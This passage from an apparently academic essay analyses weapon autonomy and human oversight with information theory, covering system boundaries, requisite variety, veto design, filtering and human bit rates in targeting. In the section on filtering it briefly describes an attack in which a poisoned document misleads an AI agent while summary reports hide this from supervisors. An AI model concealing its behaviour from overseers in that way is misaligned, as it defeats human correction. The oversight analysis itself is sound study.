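Albantakis therefore asks whether memory of past surroundings should count towards autonomy. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) links autonomy to freedom from the environment's *immediate* control, which favours a short record. For a weapon, it seems natural to start the record at activation, as the functional definition does. But then a high score may reflect internal states that designers and commanders put into the weapon beforehand.

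The score also depends on the scene. With only one plane in view, the missile has nothing to choose between and scores zero. Albantakis points out more generally that such values depend on the test environments, so they are not fixed properties of the system.

Another problem arises when a weapon affects what it sees. Bertschinger and colleagues say that their measure works well when the system does not influence its surroundings. A mine cannot change who walks past it, but a drone's position determines what its camera sees. Suppose a drone is equally likely to circle over a northern road or a southern river, and stays over the one where it starts. Its camera picture shows its position, so anyone who has the picture can predict where it will be next, and $A$ is zero. If the analyst ignores the picture and uses the plain mutual information $I(S_{n+1};S_n)$, the result is 1 bit. Both figures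 are correct, but the analyst cannot tell from either whether the picture or the drone's own setting keeps it in place.

An experimenter could settle this by feeding the northern drone a picture of the river and watching whether the drone moves. Bertschinger and colleagues use this principle to define a causal version of their measure, for cases where the analyst knows how the parts interact.

Even this does not help when two causes work only in combination. Suppose an air-defence gun stores a secret code of 0 or 1, receives a reply of 0 or 1 from an approaching plane, and fires if the two differ. If all combinations are equally likely, neither the code nor the reply alone gives any information about whether the gun will fire, but together they determine it. The formula gives $A=1$ bit while $I(S_{n+1};S_n)=0$, and Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases nobody can attribute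 the result to the system or its surroundings alone. The same difficulty arises when a strike requires an officer and a machine to agree.

### Weapon, crew or headquarters

All these calculations assume somebody has already separated the system from its surroundings. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) argues that drawing this boundary requires both causal relations, which link one event to another, and constitutive relations, which link parts to the whole they make up. For example, an operator's command causes a drone to fire, but whether the operator is also part of the weapon system is a constitutive question that data about commands and shots cannot answer.

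Lundgren and Wood point out that NATO's glossary defines a weapon system as including the personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. This makes "without human intervention" ambiguous, because a crew member who approves a shot is then part of the system.

The choice of boundary changes the result, as three versions of one example show. A drone watches a road, and tonight it will attack either every truck or none. An outside observer thinks the two equally likely. In the first version, headquarters decides at dusk and repeats the order every minute, the operator passes it on, and the drone obeys. In the second, headquarters leaves the choice to the operator, who decides at dusk and keeps to that decision. In the third, nobody gives an order, and the drone follows a rule it learned on earlier flights. The record $E_n$ again covers only the present, and anyone outside the boundary counts as part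 of the surroundings.

| What counts as the system | Headquarters chooses | Operator chooses | Drone's learned rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Drone and operator | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Drone, operator and headquarters | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The effect on the trucks is the same in all three versions. The versions differ in the boundary at which the score first rises above zero, which includes whoever or whatever made the choice. The measure is more useful for finding that boundary than for labelling a weapon as autonomous.

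The score never falls from one row of the table to the next. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that, in general, enlarging a system never lowers its measured autonomy. An army will therefore score at least as high as any of its drones. Even adding an unrelated clock would raise the score if the outsider didn't know the time, because the clock's present state predicts its next one.

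Krakauer and colleagues, who wanted to find the boundaries of living things without assuming them, also look at how much new information flows in from outside:

$$nC = I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

Here $nC$ stands for "non-closure". They treat a rise in $A$ together with a fall in $nC$ as evidence of a better boundary. The clock fails this test because including it leaves the inflow unchanged. If headquarters changes its orders during the night, including headquarters can pass the test, because the orders no longer cross the boundary. But the inflow can rise again if the staff are reacting to reports from elsewhere.

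Real targeting chains have many more members than this one. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, ship transponders and social media. The company says it can alert people when conditions they have set are met. Wood, Robbins and colleagues class such software as decision support and discuss autonomous weapons separately, because criticisms of one kind of system do not always apply to another. This separation is sensible for writing rules, but it can hide how decision-support software contributes to an attack. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2021) gives the example of ATLAS, an American army project to help vehicle crews find targets faster. The army stressed that ATLAS could not pull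 the trigger, but its software would draw up the list of objects from which the crew chose. The decision to fire would be human, but a system boundary drawn to include the list would also take in a good deal of machine selection.

### Autonomy as an arrangement of people and machines

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for autonomy in the weapon itself. Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, trace ideas of autonomy through early cybernetics and later robotics, and argue for a wider unit of analysis, in which autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines. On this view, a drone flies "by itself" only because engineers chose its categories, analysts labelled its training pictures, technicians maintain it and a commander sent it up. Suchman had written earlier that when others lose sight of the work people do to make machines usable, "humans disappear and artifacts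 are mystified".

Weber and Suchman oppose the automation of weapons and reject the idea that it is an inevitable advance. If autonomy results from what people do, people can arrange things differently, and someone must be accountable for the present arrangement. The drone example partly supports them, because someone who looked only at the drone would have missed the choice that headquarters made. But including engineers, analysts, technicians and commanders in the arrangement makes individual contributions harder to see, and an inquiry still has to work out what each of them changed.

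In *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), Schwarz is more concerned with how such arrangements affect the people inside them. Software can work only with what somebody has turned into data, and its screens prompt the operator to act, and to act quickly. Operators who spend their days this way become "modular" parts of the system, and Schwarz fears that their moral judgement will become modular too, reduced to calculating the best result from the options on the screen. Following the philosopher Günther Anders, Schwarz blames the logic of machines and treats Wiener as an ally. The criticism still applies to cybernetic models of weapon crews, because they treat a person as a component.

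Schwarz's clearest example is the "ethical governor", a program that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed for armed robots. It checks each possible attack against coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then displays whether firing is permitted. Two operators together can override it. Schwarz observes that the program could not warn anyone that the robot had mistaken a soldier laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that somebody had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. An operator who sees "permission granted" may think a moral question is settled when the program has only compared data with rules. In a later essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz goes further and argues that ethics is disappearing from militaries in which AI is becoming basic infrastructure.

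The historian Peter Galison traced the habit of describing people as mechanisms to the enemy pilot whom Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor was meant to track. In Galison's reading, this pilot was a cunning opponent, unlike the subhuman enemy of wartime propaganda or the anonymous victim far below a bomber, and had merged so completely with his plane that Wiener could treat the two as one machine. Wiener went on to describe the Allied gunner in the same way, and then human beings in general.

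A defender of these models can reply that describing a person's causal role makes no claim about the person's worth. An accident investigator who estimates a driver's reaction time at 1.5 seconds does not reduce the driver to that number, and the estimate may clear the driver of blame. Wiener's career supports this reply, since he put gunners into his equations and also condemned organisations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz, *Crimes of Dispassion*, 2023).

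Galison's history shows how the idea of feedback spread. If read as an objection to using the models today, it does not count strongly against them, because an idea can outlive its original purpose. Rosenblueth applied the same idea to patients whose hands shook, so using it does not require treating the person being modelled as an enemy.

The reply is weaker against Schwarz, who worries about what happens when designers build real systems around the model. Suppose tests show that an operator needs eight seconds to confirm a target, so the designers allow eight seconds. An operator with a doubt that would take a minute to think through now has no time for it, even though nobody has made any claim about the operator's worth. Experiments are needed to establish how often this narrows people's moral judgement. Schwarz draws on studies of people who trust computers too readily and on research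 into commercial screens and games, and acknowledges that little work exists on military ones.

The reply also does not answer Weber and Suchman's objection, because the analyst chooses whom to include before calculating anyone's causal role. An analyst who models only an officer and a piece of software may attribute most of a decision to the officer while leaving out the staff who set the software's threshold. The analyst can at least state the boundary and repeat the calculation with a wider one.

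## How much control an operator's information allows

After deciding which people and machines belong to the system, an analyst asks how much the operator can change. Skill and effort matter, but they cannot make up for too few possible responses or too little information about the situation. Cybernetics and information theory measure both shortages, and the same limits apply whether the operator is a person, a computer or a whole headquarters.

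### Enough responses for the situations

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. By "variety" he meant the number of different possibilities, which can also be expressed in bits. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, points out that the law is a mathematical theorem, not a physical law, so anyone who applies it to a weapon has to check that its assumptions hold.

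A hypothetical gun turret can face 16 directions. A target's position relative to the barrel is numbered clockwise from 0, straight ahead, to 15. If all 16 positions are equally likely, the uncertainty is 4 bits. The turret's computer proposes only a half-turn, which the operator can accept or refuse. An operator who sees the target perfectly refuses when it is at positions 0 to 7 and accepts when it is at 8 to 15, so the target always ends up between 0 and 7. That leaves eight equally likely positions, or 3 bits of uncertainty. The gun ends up pointing at the target only if the target started at position 0 or 8. To aim at the target every time, the operator would need 16 different turns to choose from.

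For the general rule, write $D$ for the situation (Ashby's "disturbance"), $R$ for the response and $E$ for the outcome, which $D$ and $R$ together determine. Assume that under any one response, different situations lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work back to the situation, so the pair $(D,R)$ and the pair $(E,R)$ carry the same uncertainty. The uncertainty about a pair is at least as large as the uncertainty about either member, and at most the sum of the two. Hence

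$$H(D) \le H(D,R) = H(E,R) \le H(E) + H(R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad H(E) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

For the turret, $H(E) \ge 4 - 1 = 3$ bits.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference page on the subject, subtracts a further term for buffering, which is protection that works without anyone choosing a response. For example, if thick armour halves the number of different effects that incoming fire can have on a crew, it saves them 1 bit. A shell with a wide burst similarly saves the gunner bits because neighbouring directions no longer need different turns, but it also endangers anyone standing in those directions.

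How much variety an operator needs depends on how the analyst counts situations. Two situations that call for the same response count as one, and Ryan remarks that the law relies heavily on this rule. Suppose there are 16 kinds of aircraft, one hostile and fifteen harmless, and the operator only has to decide whether to shoot. Two responses are then enough, and an operator who can recognise the hostile kind will get every case right. With the same two responses, the operator would usually fail if the task were to choose which of 16 places to defend. An operator who can only answer yes or no may therefore have enough variety to decide whether a proposed shot should go ahead, but far too little to decide what to do instead.

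An operator may also have a response available but not use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it includes in a system's variety whether the system's decision-making will actually use the power it has. The entropy of the operator's responses reflects this use. An operator who approves 99 proposals in 100 has a response entropy of 0.08 bits, however many buttons are on the console. This figure alone is not enough to tell whether the operator was negligent or the proposals were good.

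Some settings have no fixed list of possible situations. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applies Ashby's idea to the military command of operations in computer networks. It describes the variety of cyberspace as effectively boundless, because people keep building new software on top of old and a few altered bits can disable a system. $H(D)$ then has no settled value, so a commander can use the law to anticipate a shortfall but not to measure it.

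### What feedback can add

An operator with 16 buttons and a blindfold has enough responses but no way to choose among them. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that takes account of what the controller knows. Write $X$ for the state of things before the controller acts, $X'$ for the state afterwards, and $C$ for the controller's own state, which reflects what it has learned and fixes what it does. The controller removes $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$ bits of uncertainty. The theorem is

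$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that any fixed instruction, given without looking, could remove. Each bit that the controller learns about the state is worth at most one extra bit of control.

Their example is a switch with two states, such as a road barrier. An operator wants the barrier closed but has only a button that switches it between open and closed. If the barrier is equally likely to be open or closed and the operator cannot see it, neither pressing the button nor leaving it alone reduces the uncertainty about its final state, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}} = 0$. If the operator also has a status light that is right 90% of the time, and presses whenever it shows "open", the barrier ends up closed 90% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and this reduction of 0.53 bits equals the information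 the light supplied. If the button could only close the barrier, always pressing it would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without the light.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof. Once the controller has a particular reading $c$, it applies one particular action to whatever uncertainty is left, just as a fixed instruction would. It can therefore remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ from that remainder. Averaging over all readings gives

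$$H(X'|C) \ge H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}$$

Somebody who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as somebody who does, so $H(X') \ge H(X'|C)$. Combining the two inequalities and subtracting from $H(X)$ leaves $I(X;C) + \Delta H_{\text{open}}$, since $H(X) - H(X|C) = I(X;C)$.

The proof needs an unusual meaning of "best fixed instruction". Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to arrive by any of four roads. Guards can divert traffic from roads 1 and 2 to a checkpoint, leaving roads 3 and 4 open to two separate villages. Or they can divert roads 3 and 4 to the checkpoint and leave 1 and 2 open to two other villages. Either diversion, set up blindly, cuts the uncertainty about where the vehicle ends up from 2 bits to 1.5. If a sensor reports which pair of roads the vehicle is on, which is 1 bit of information, the guards can send every vehicle to the checkpoint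 and remove all 2 bits. That 1 bit of information therefore removes 1.5 bits more than the blind diversion did. The theorem still holds because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most uncertainty a fixed instruction could remove for *any* mix of traffic, not just the actual one. If vehicles came only by roads 1 and 2, the first diversion would remove 1 bit, so the theorem's limit is $1 + 1 = 2$ bits, the amount the guards remove with the sensor.

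The theorem also does not guarantee that a controller can reduce uncertainty by as much as the information it receives. Suppose the barrier is open only 20% of the time and the light is still right 90% of the time. The light now supplies about 0.36 bits, but an operator who obeys it reduces uncertainty about the barrier's state by only about 0.25 bits. The barrier ends up closed 97% of the time when the light shows "closed", but only 69% of the time when it shows "open" and the operator presses the button. The operator knows which case applies but has no further action that would use this knowledge to make the barrier more likely to be closed.

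Ashby's law is a special case of the theorem. If different situations lead to different outcomes under every response, a fixed instruction removes no uncertainty, and the outcome retains at least $H(D) - I(D;R)$ bits. A response cannot carry more information about the situation than its own entropy, which gives Ashby's bound of $H(D) - H(R)$. His law therefore describes an operator who sees everything relevant. If the turret operator picks the correct half-circle only nine times in ten, the yes-or-no choice removes 0.53 bits instead of 1, and 3.47 of the 4 bits remain.

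Sometimes every available action makes the system's state less certain. If, between corrections, gusts double the number of places a drone might be, the pilot needs 1 bit of new information per correction just to stop the uncertainty growing. A second look at the same picture doesn't help, because it adds no new information. The number of bits per second a person can supply also limits control.

### When everything comes through the label

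Many operators see the target only through a machine's label. Write $X$ for what the object really is, $Y$ for the label and $C$ for the operator's decision. Assume that the operator brings no knowledge of their own, so that $C$ depends on $X$ only by way of $Y$. For someone who already has the label, the decision reveals nothing more about the object. What the label and the decision reveal together is therefore just $I(X;Y)$. Counted in the other order, it is what the decision reveals plus whatever the label adds to that, which cannot be negative:

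$$I(X;Y) = I(X;C) + I(X;Y|C) \ge I(X;C)$$

By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can lose information about its source but cannot create any. Combined with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, this means that an operator who depends on the label can add no more control than the information in the label allows.

Take the classifier from earlier, which gets 90% right when half of 100 objects are targets. Its label carries 0.53 bits. An operator who follows it with probability $q$ and otherwise does the opposite is right with probability

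$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

Accuracy is highest at $q = 1$, where the operator accepts every label and is right 90% of the time. An operator who tries to be careful by overruling one label in five, without any other information about the objects, is right 74% of the time. More time to think or a higher rank would not help, because neither provides evidence about the particular object.

That figure assumes that targets and harmless objects are equally common. Suppose instead that only 10 objects in 1,000 are targets. The classifier, still right 90% of the time on each kind, labels 9 of the targets and 99 harmless objects as targets. An operator who knows how rare targets are can refuse every attack and be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for one who follows the labels, but still cannot tell the 9 targets from the 99 harmless objects. An operator without independent knowledge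 can therefore use a veto to shut the weapon down, which is sometimes the right decision, but cannot identify its individual mistakes.

### What a useful veto needs

In the earlier example of 100 objects, the operator could also examine each one separately from the machine. This examination alone would be right 80% of the time, making it less accurate than the machine. The operator would approve an attack only when the machine had marked the object as a target and the operator agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the operator and the machine make the same mistakes.

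| Who decides | Targets attacked, of 50 | Others attacked, of 50 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who follows the label | 45 | 5 | 90 |
| Operator whose mistakes are independent of the machine's | 36 | 1 | 85 |
| Operator who makes all the machine's mistakes and some others | 40 | 5 | 85 |

If the operator's mistakes are independent of the machine's, the veto reduces wrongful attacks from five to one but adds nine missed targets. If the operator is also wrong about every object the machine gets wrong, the veto prevents no wrongful attacks and only adds missed targets. The two operators are equally accurate, both alone and in combination with the machine, so a test that reported only accuracy could not distinguish them.

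A veto is therefore useful only if the operator has a source of information whose errors differ from the machine's. A second person watching the same hazy video is a poor source, because haze that misleads the software may mislead the person too. An observer on the ground is better, as is an officer who knows that a market fills the road on Tuesdays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about commercial software agents, arguing that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if the person can "independently see into the loop".

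The operator also needs information about what the veto is meant to protect. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues, in the context of auditing AI agents, that a regulator can maintain a legal condition only if someone can measure it, a channel reports it, a decision rule uses the report and an intervention follows. For example, an operator may be ordered to call off any strike that would kill more than two civilians. If no sensor can count the people inside a building, the operator cannot carry out that order, even with a working stop button.

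Refusing must also be a tolerable choice. An operator who doubts that an approaching object is a missile may still approve the shot if refusing could lead to the loss of the ship. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that oversight requires meaningful alternatives. A third option, such as holding fire while collecting data from another sensor, raises the operator's maximum response entropy from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. More usefully, it can provide the missing information.

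### Amplifying the operator

If one person has too few responses, the usual remedy is to multiply them. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, worked this out for organisations. As Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, recount, Beer advised managers to amplify their own variety and to reduce the variety that reaches them. Telukunta and colleagues apply this to people who supervise teams of AI agents, and they write the requirement as

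$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

$V$ is the number of different possibilities, and $G$ is the gain from rules, delegation and filtering. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, because a crew that copes with an average day may fail in a raid. For the turret, the operator's 2 responses multiplied by a gain of 8 match the 16 positions. The operator therefore supplies 1 of the 4 bits needed, and rules, delegation and filtering have to supply the other 3.

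If the operator says only "engage" or "hold", those 3 bits must come from elsewhere. Suppose a standing rule makes the turret's computer turn the gun towards any target it detects. The gun points the right way every time, but the computer's sensor determines the direction and somebody else wrote the rule. The operator and the computer together satisfy Ashby's law, while the operator alone still chooses between two possibilities. Calling the result "amplified human control" credits the operator with choices that the rule's author and the machine made.

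Delegation to other people, by contrast, adds human judgement. Four crew members might each watch a quarter of the horizon and choose among the four turns that apply to that quarter. Beer held that each working unit should contain the whole regulating structure in miniature. In an air-defence force, each battery would have its own sensors and the power to decide and to stop, within limits set by headquarters. Delegation is the more expensive remedy, and it creates more opportunities for two batteries to work against each other.

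Telukunta and colleagues conclude that unaided human oversight of AI agents fails "mathematically, not managerially", because the agents' possible behaviours multiply while a person's capacity does not. This goes further than Ashby's law. It follows only if different behaviours need different responses, and a single stop button may deal with thousands of behaviours. They also state the requirement in terms of entropy, as $H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A|O)$, where $O$ is the oversight and $A$ is the agents. The right-hand side equals the mutual information $I(A;O)$, which can never exceed $H(O)$, so the inequality holds even for oversight that has no connection to the agents. The argument therefore depends on the inequality with $G$, and their three studies count incidents, software tools and company deployments without measuring either side of it.

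Documented failures of AI agents offer some indirect support. Telukunta and colleagues examined 62 of them and found a weakness in supervision in 69%. They named it as the primary cause in only two failures, partly because their method assigned each failure to the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it. The collection leaves out physical robots, so it applies to weapons only by analogy. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* uses Ashby's law more cautiously. It argues that an audit at a single moment cannot by itself regulate agents that keep producing new behaviour, and describes this as an application of the law, not a proof.

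### What filtering costs

Filtering is the easiest way to reduce an operator's workload, but it hides information by design. Suppose software proposes 1,000 vehicles a week as targets, of which 20 are civilian. It approves 950 itself and sends an operator the 50 it is least sure about. Those 50 include 12 of the civilian vehicles, and the operator recognises 10. Ten civilian vehicles are still approved as targets, including eight that the operator never saw. Even a perfect operator would miss those eight. The data-processing inequality applies to the filter as well, so no one can recover from the 50 cases the information that the software discarded with the other 950.

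A filter that works by confidence passes on the cases in which the software's confidence is low, but keeps back those it gets wrong with high confidence. If its training pictures never included a certain kind of farm truck, the software may classify every such truck as a rocket launcher with high confidence. Checking a random sample of the cleared cases would partly remedy this. A weekly sample of 50 from the 950 would include one of the eight hidden mistakes only about every two or three weeks, so it would protect hardly anyone. Over a year, though, it would include about 22, enough to show that the filter is letting civilian vehicles through.

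Summaries also filter what an operator sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it. A commander who approves "strike the vehicles leaving the depot" cannot notice that the software has mistaken a bus for a lorry. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving supervisors structured reports instead of raw records, but they also describe a possible attack in which a poisoned document misleads an agent and the reports sent to supervisors make its behaviour look normal. A supervisor who sees only those reports, like an operator who sees only a label, lacks the information to notice the problem.

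Organisations filter information in the same way, and bad news tends to get lost on its way up. If each of five levels of command passes on four warnings out of five, only about a third reach the top. Beer proposed an alarm channel that takes sufficiently serious warnings straight to the person in charge. This avoids the losses at each level, but a person or machine must still recognise that the matter is serious, and a system that has mistaken the bus for a lorry would not trigger the alarm.

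### Possibilities and their moral weight

The main objection to all these limits is that entropy and mutual information don't measure how good or bad an outcome is. If the battery in the earlier example is ordered to shoot down all 16 kinds of aircraft, and every shot succeeds, the outcome is certain. This removes four bits of uncertainty without anyone learning anything about the aircraft. It is consistent with Ashby's law because one response now leads to the same outcome in all 16 situations. Touchette and Lloyd state explicitly that this kind of action needs no information. An order never to fire makes the outcome just as certain, so the two orders get the same score even though the first leads to a massacre.

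Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control takes more than limiting entropy, though they considered the ability to limit it a prerequisite. Chin and colleagues supply part of what is missing by defining control as starting with a goal. If the goal is to attack targets and spare everyone else, information becomes necessary again. When targets and harmless objects are equally common, an attacker who always treats the two differently needs 1 bit of information about each object, whereas one who fires at everything needs none. But an attacker who spared the targets and hit only the others would need the same bit, so the information needed to spare harmless people can also be used to attack them.

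An analyst can partly fix this by weighting the outcomes. In the two-look veto example, an operator who considers a wrongful attack as bad as one missed target should ignore their own look and follow the label, because the veto prevents four wrongful attacks but misses nine targets. If a wrongful attack is as bad as three missed targets, the veto is worth using. Entropy cannot supply this weight, and neither can any measure of an operator's responsibility built on entropy alone.

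The question that yields more information can be less useful for control. Suppose a weapon is about to strike one of 16 buildings, all equally likely, and one of them is a hospital. The operator can ask one yes/no question before deciding whether to stop it. "Is it in the northern half of the town?" yields a full bit. "Is it the hospital?" yields only 0.34 bits on average, but it is the better question because the answer always settles whether the weapon would hit the hospital.

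## Speed, delay and the rate at which humans can steer

An operator can have the right controls and good information and still act too late. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputes the idea that people can always interrupt a machine because they built it. Draughts-playing machines could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener thought that people might eventually understand whatever such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished.

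A stop button is therefore not enough, because the operator of a fast machine may not know, in Wiener's words, "until too late" that it needs to be turned off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signals report the position of the legs.

Slow processes can cause the same trouble. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs at full output, and its owner goes bankrupt because nobody noticed that production should have stopped six months earlier. The risk depends on how long people take to understand the situation compared with how long it takes to go wrong. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time had better be quite sure, before starting it, that they have given it the purpose they really want.

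### How many bits a runaway error needs

Wiener put no numbers on this warning, but control engineers later worked out a minimum for one kind of system. A system is unstable if small errors grow by themselves, as when a broom balanced on a palm begins to tip. It is linear if doubling an error doubles everything that follows from it. A linear system can have several independent patterns of error, and each step of time multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor, its eigenvalue. The data-rate theorem gives the rate $R$, in bits per step, at which a controller must receive information to keep the errors from growing without limit:

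$$R > \sum_{|\eta_i|\ge 1}\log_2|\eta_i|$$

The $\eta_i$ are the unstable eigenvalues, those with a magnitude of 1 or more. The controller needs no information about errors that shrink by themselves. If one error doubles every second and another quadruples, the controller needs more than $1 + 2 = 3$ bits per second. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit this form of the theorem to Girish Nair and Robin Evans.

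Take a drone whose distance from its intended path doubles every second unless someone corrects it. Let $w$ be the width, in metres, of the range in which the drone might be, and suppose that gusts add one metre to it every second. If the controller receives one of $M$ different messages each second, the best scheme divides the range into $M$ equal parts and reports which part the drone is in:

$$w_{n+1} = \frac{2}{M}\,w_n + 1$$

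Starting from a range of 10 metres, the results are as follows.

| Different messages | Bits per second | Range after 10 seconds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 11 km | Doubles every second |
| 2 | 1 | 20 m | Grows by 1 m every second |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3.1 m | Settles at 3 m |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 m | Settles at 2 m |

Exactly 1 bit per second cancels the doubling but leaves no capacity to correct for the gusts. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that when each step multiplies the error by $a$, the controller needs $\lfloor a\rfloor + 1$ different messages, where $\lfloor a\rfloor$ is $a$ rounded down. If the error doubles, the controller therefore needs three messages. If it grows by a factor of 1.9, two are enough, so a single "left" or "right" each second can steer the drone. To cope with occasional huge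 gusts, the controller uses some messages to check whether the drone has left the expected range and, if so, searches ever wider ranges until it finds the drone.

A system can be stable in this sense and still be imprecise. With a factor of 1.9 and two messages, the range settles at 20 metres, which may be wide enough to include a neighbouring house.

Reliability matters as well as the average rate. Suppose one message in ten goes missing and the error doubles with each loss. Three losses in a row have a one-in-a-thousand chance and multiply the error by 8; six in a row have a one-in-a-million chance and multiply it by 64. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over most noisy channels the chance of a large error can fall only in this gradual way as the error's size increases. A person who occasionally misreads a screen is also a noisy channel, so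 an operator who is fast enough on average may still allow a rare and very large error.

### When a correct correction does harm

Delay causes trouble even when no information is missing. Suppose a gun points 10 metres to the right of its target and would stay there if left alone. An operator measures the error perfectly every second and orders a correction of exactly the same size. If the order takes effect before the next measurement, the error disappears in one step. If it takes effect two seconds later than that, the error $x$ follows

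$$x_{n+1} = x_n - x_{n-2}$$

Starting with three readings of 10 metres, the errors run 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40. Each order matched the error at the time, but the operator kept correcting an error that earlier orders were about to remove. The gun ended up four times as far off as it would have been without any corrections.

The operator could make smaller corrections, or remember which orders are still on their way and allow for them. Neither remedy helps when something new happens during the delay. For example, suppose a munition is heading for the spot on a road where a bus is now, and the operator redirects it to an empty stretch 50 metres ahead of the bus. The order takes five seconds to work, and in that time the bus, travelling at 10 metres a second, reaches the new aim point just as the munition does. Without the order, the munition would have hit an empty road.

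Rate and delay are therefore separate limits. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to channels with a constant delay, so a late message can still stabilise a linear system. But an error that doubles every second is 32 times larger after five seconds. A higher data rate cannot undo growth that has already happened.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people supply information through their behaviour at about 10 bits per second. The estimate is based on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and two actions count as different only if the difference matters to the task. Hitting a key slightly harder, for example, adds no information because it does not change the text. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character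 carries only about 1 bit, so the typist supplies about 10 bits per second.

People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers do not explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second.

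Laboratory work supports the same conclusion. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task. Response time rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, which implies a constant number of bits per second. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second. They also list 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, so their overall figure of ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. This imprecision hardly affects their main argument, which compares that figure with the roughly one billion bits per second arriving through the senses, but it matters more when deciding how many screens one operator can watch.

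The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute how much the figure covers. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals for standing, walking or recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) adds that the measurements all come from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task, so they do not show whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the brain.

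The objection matters for a pilot flying by hand, because much of that steering is practised and unconscious. It matters less for an officer deciding whether a van is a military vehicle, because that is the kind of conscious task for which Sauerbrei concedes the point.

At 10 bits per second, a person could in theory stabilize nine drones whose errors double every second, since each drone requires slightly more than 1 bit per second. Delay would usually be the tighter limit. Controlling an error that doubles every 0.2 seconds requires only a little over 5 bits per second, but if the operator takes 0.4 seconds to respond, the error will have grown to four times the size they saw.

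Designers avoid both limits by giving the fast corrections to an autopilot. Jiang describes the same division of labour in a person solving a Rubik's cube, who makes only a few high-level choices per second while trained fingers, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Supervisory control can therefore work despite the slow human rate, provided that the person's decisions concern things that change slowly enough.

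### Understanding takes longer than answering

An approval carries at most 1 bit. Even one approval a second would use only a tenth of the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate, so pressing the button is never the bottleneck. Reviewers spend their time understanding the case, and may need to know how old a picture is, whether the building has changed hands, and who else is inside.

Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began that February. A single reviewer handling 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Because a yes-or-no approval carries at most one bit, the reviewer's decisions would have carried at most 0.012 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite an average adult reading speed of about 238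 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, the reviewer could read about 340 words per target, with no time left to look at a photograph or ask a question.

Teams working in parallel have proportionally longer. With $k$ teams on duty at all times, each target gets $86.4k$ seconds:

| Teams on duty | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

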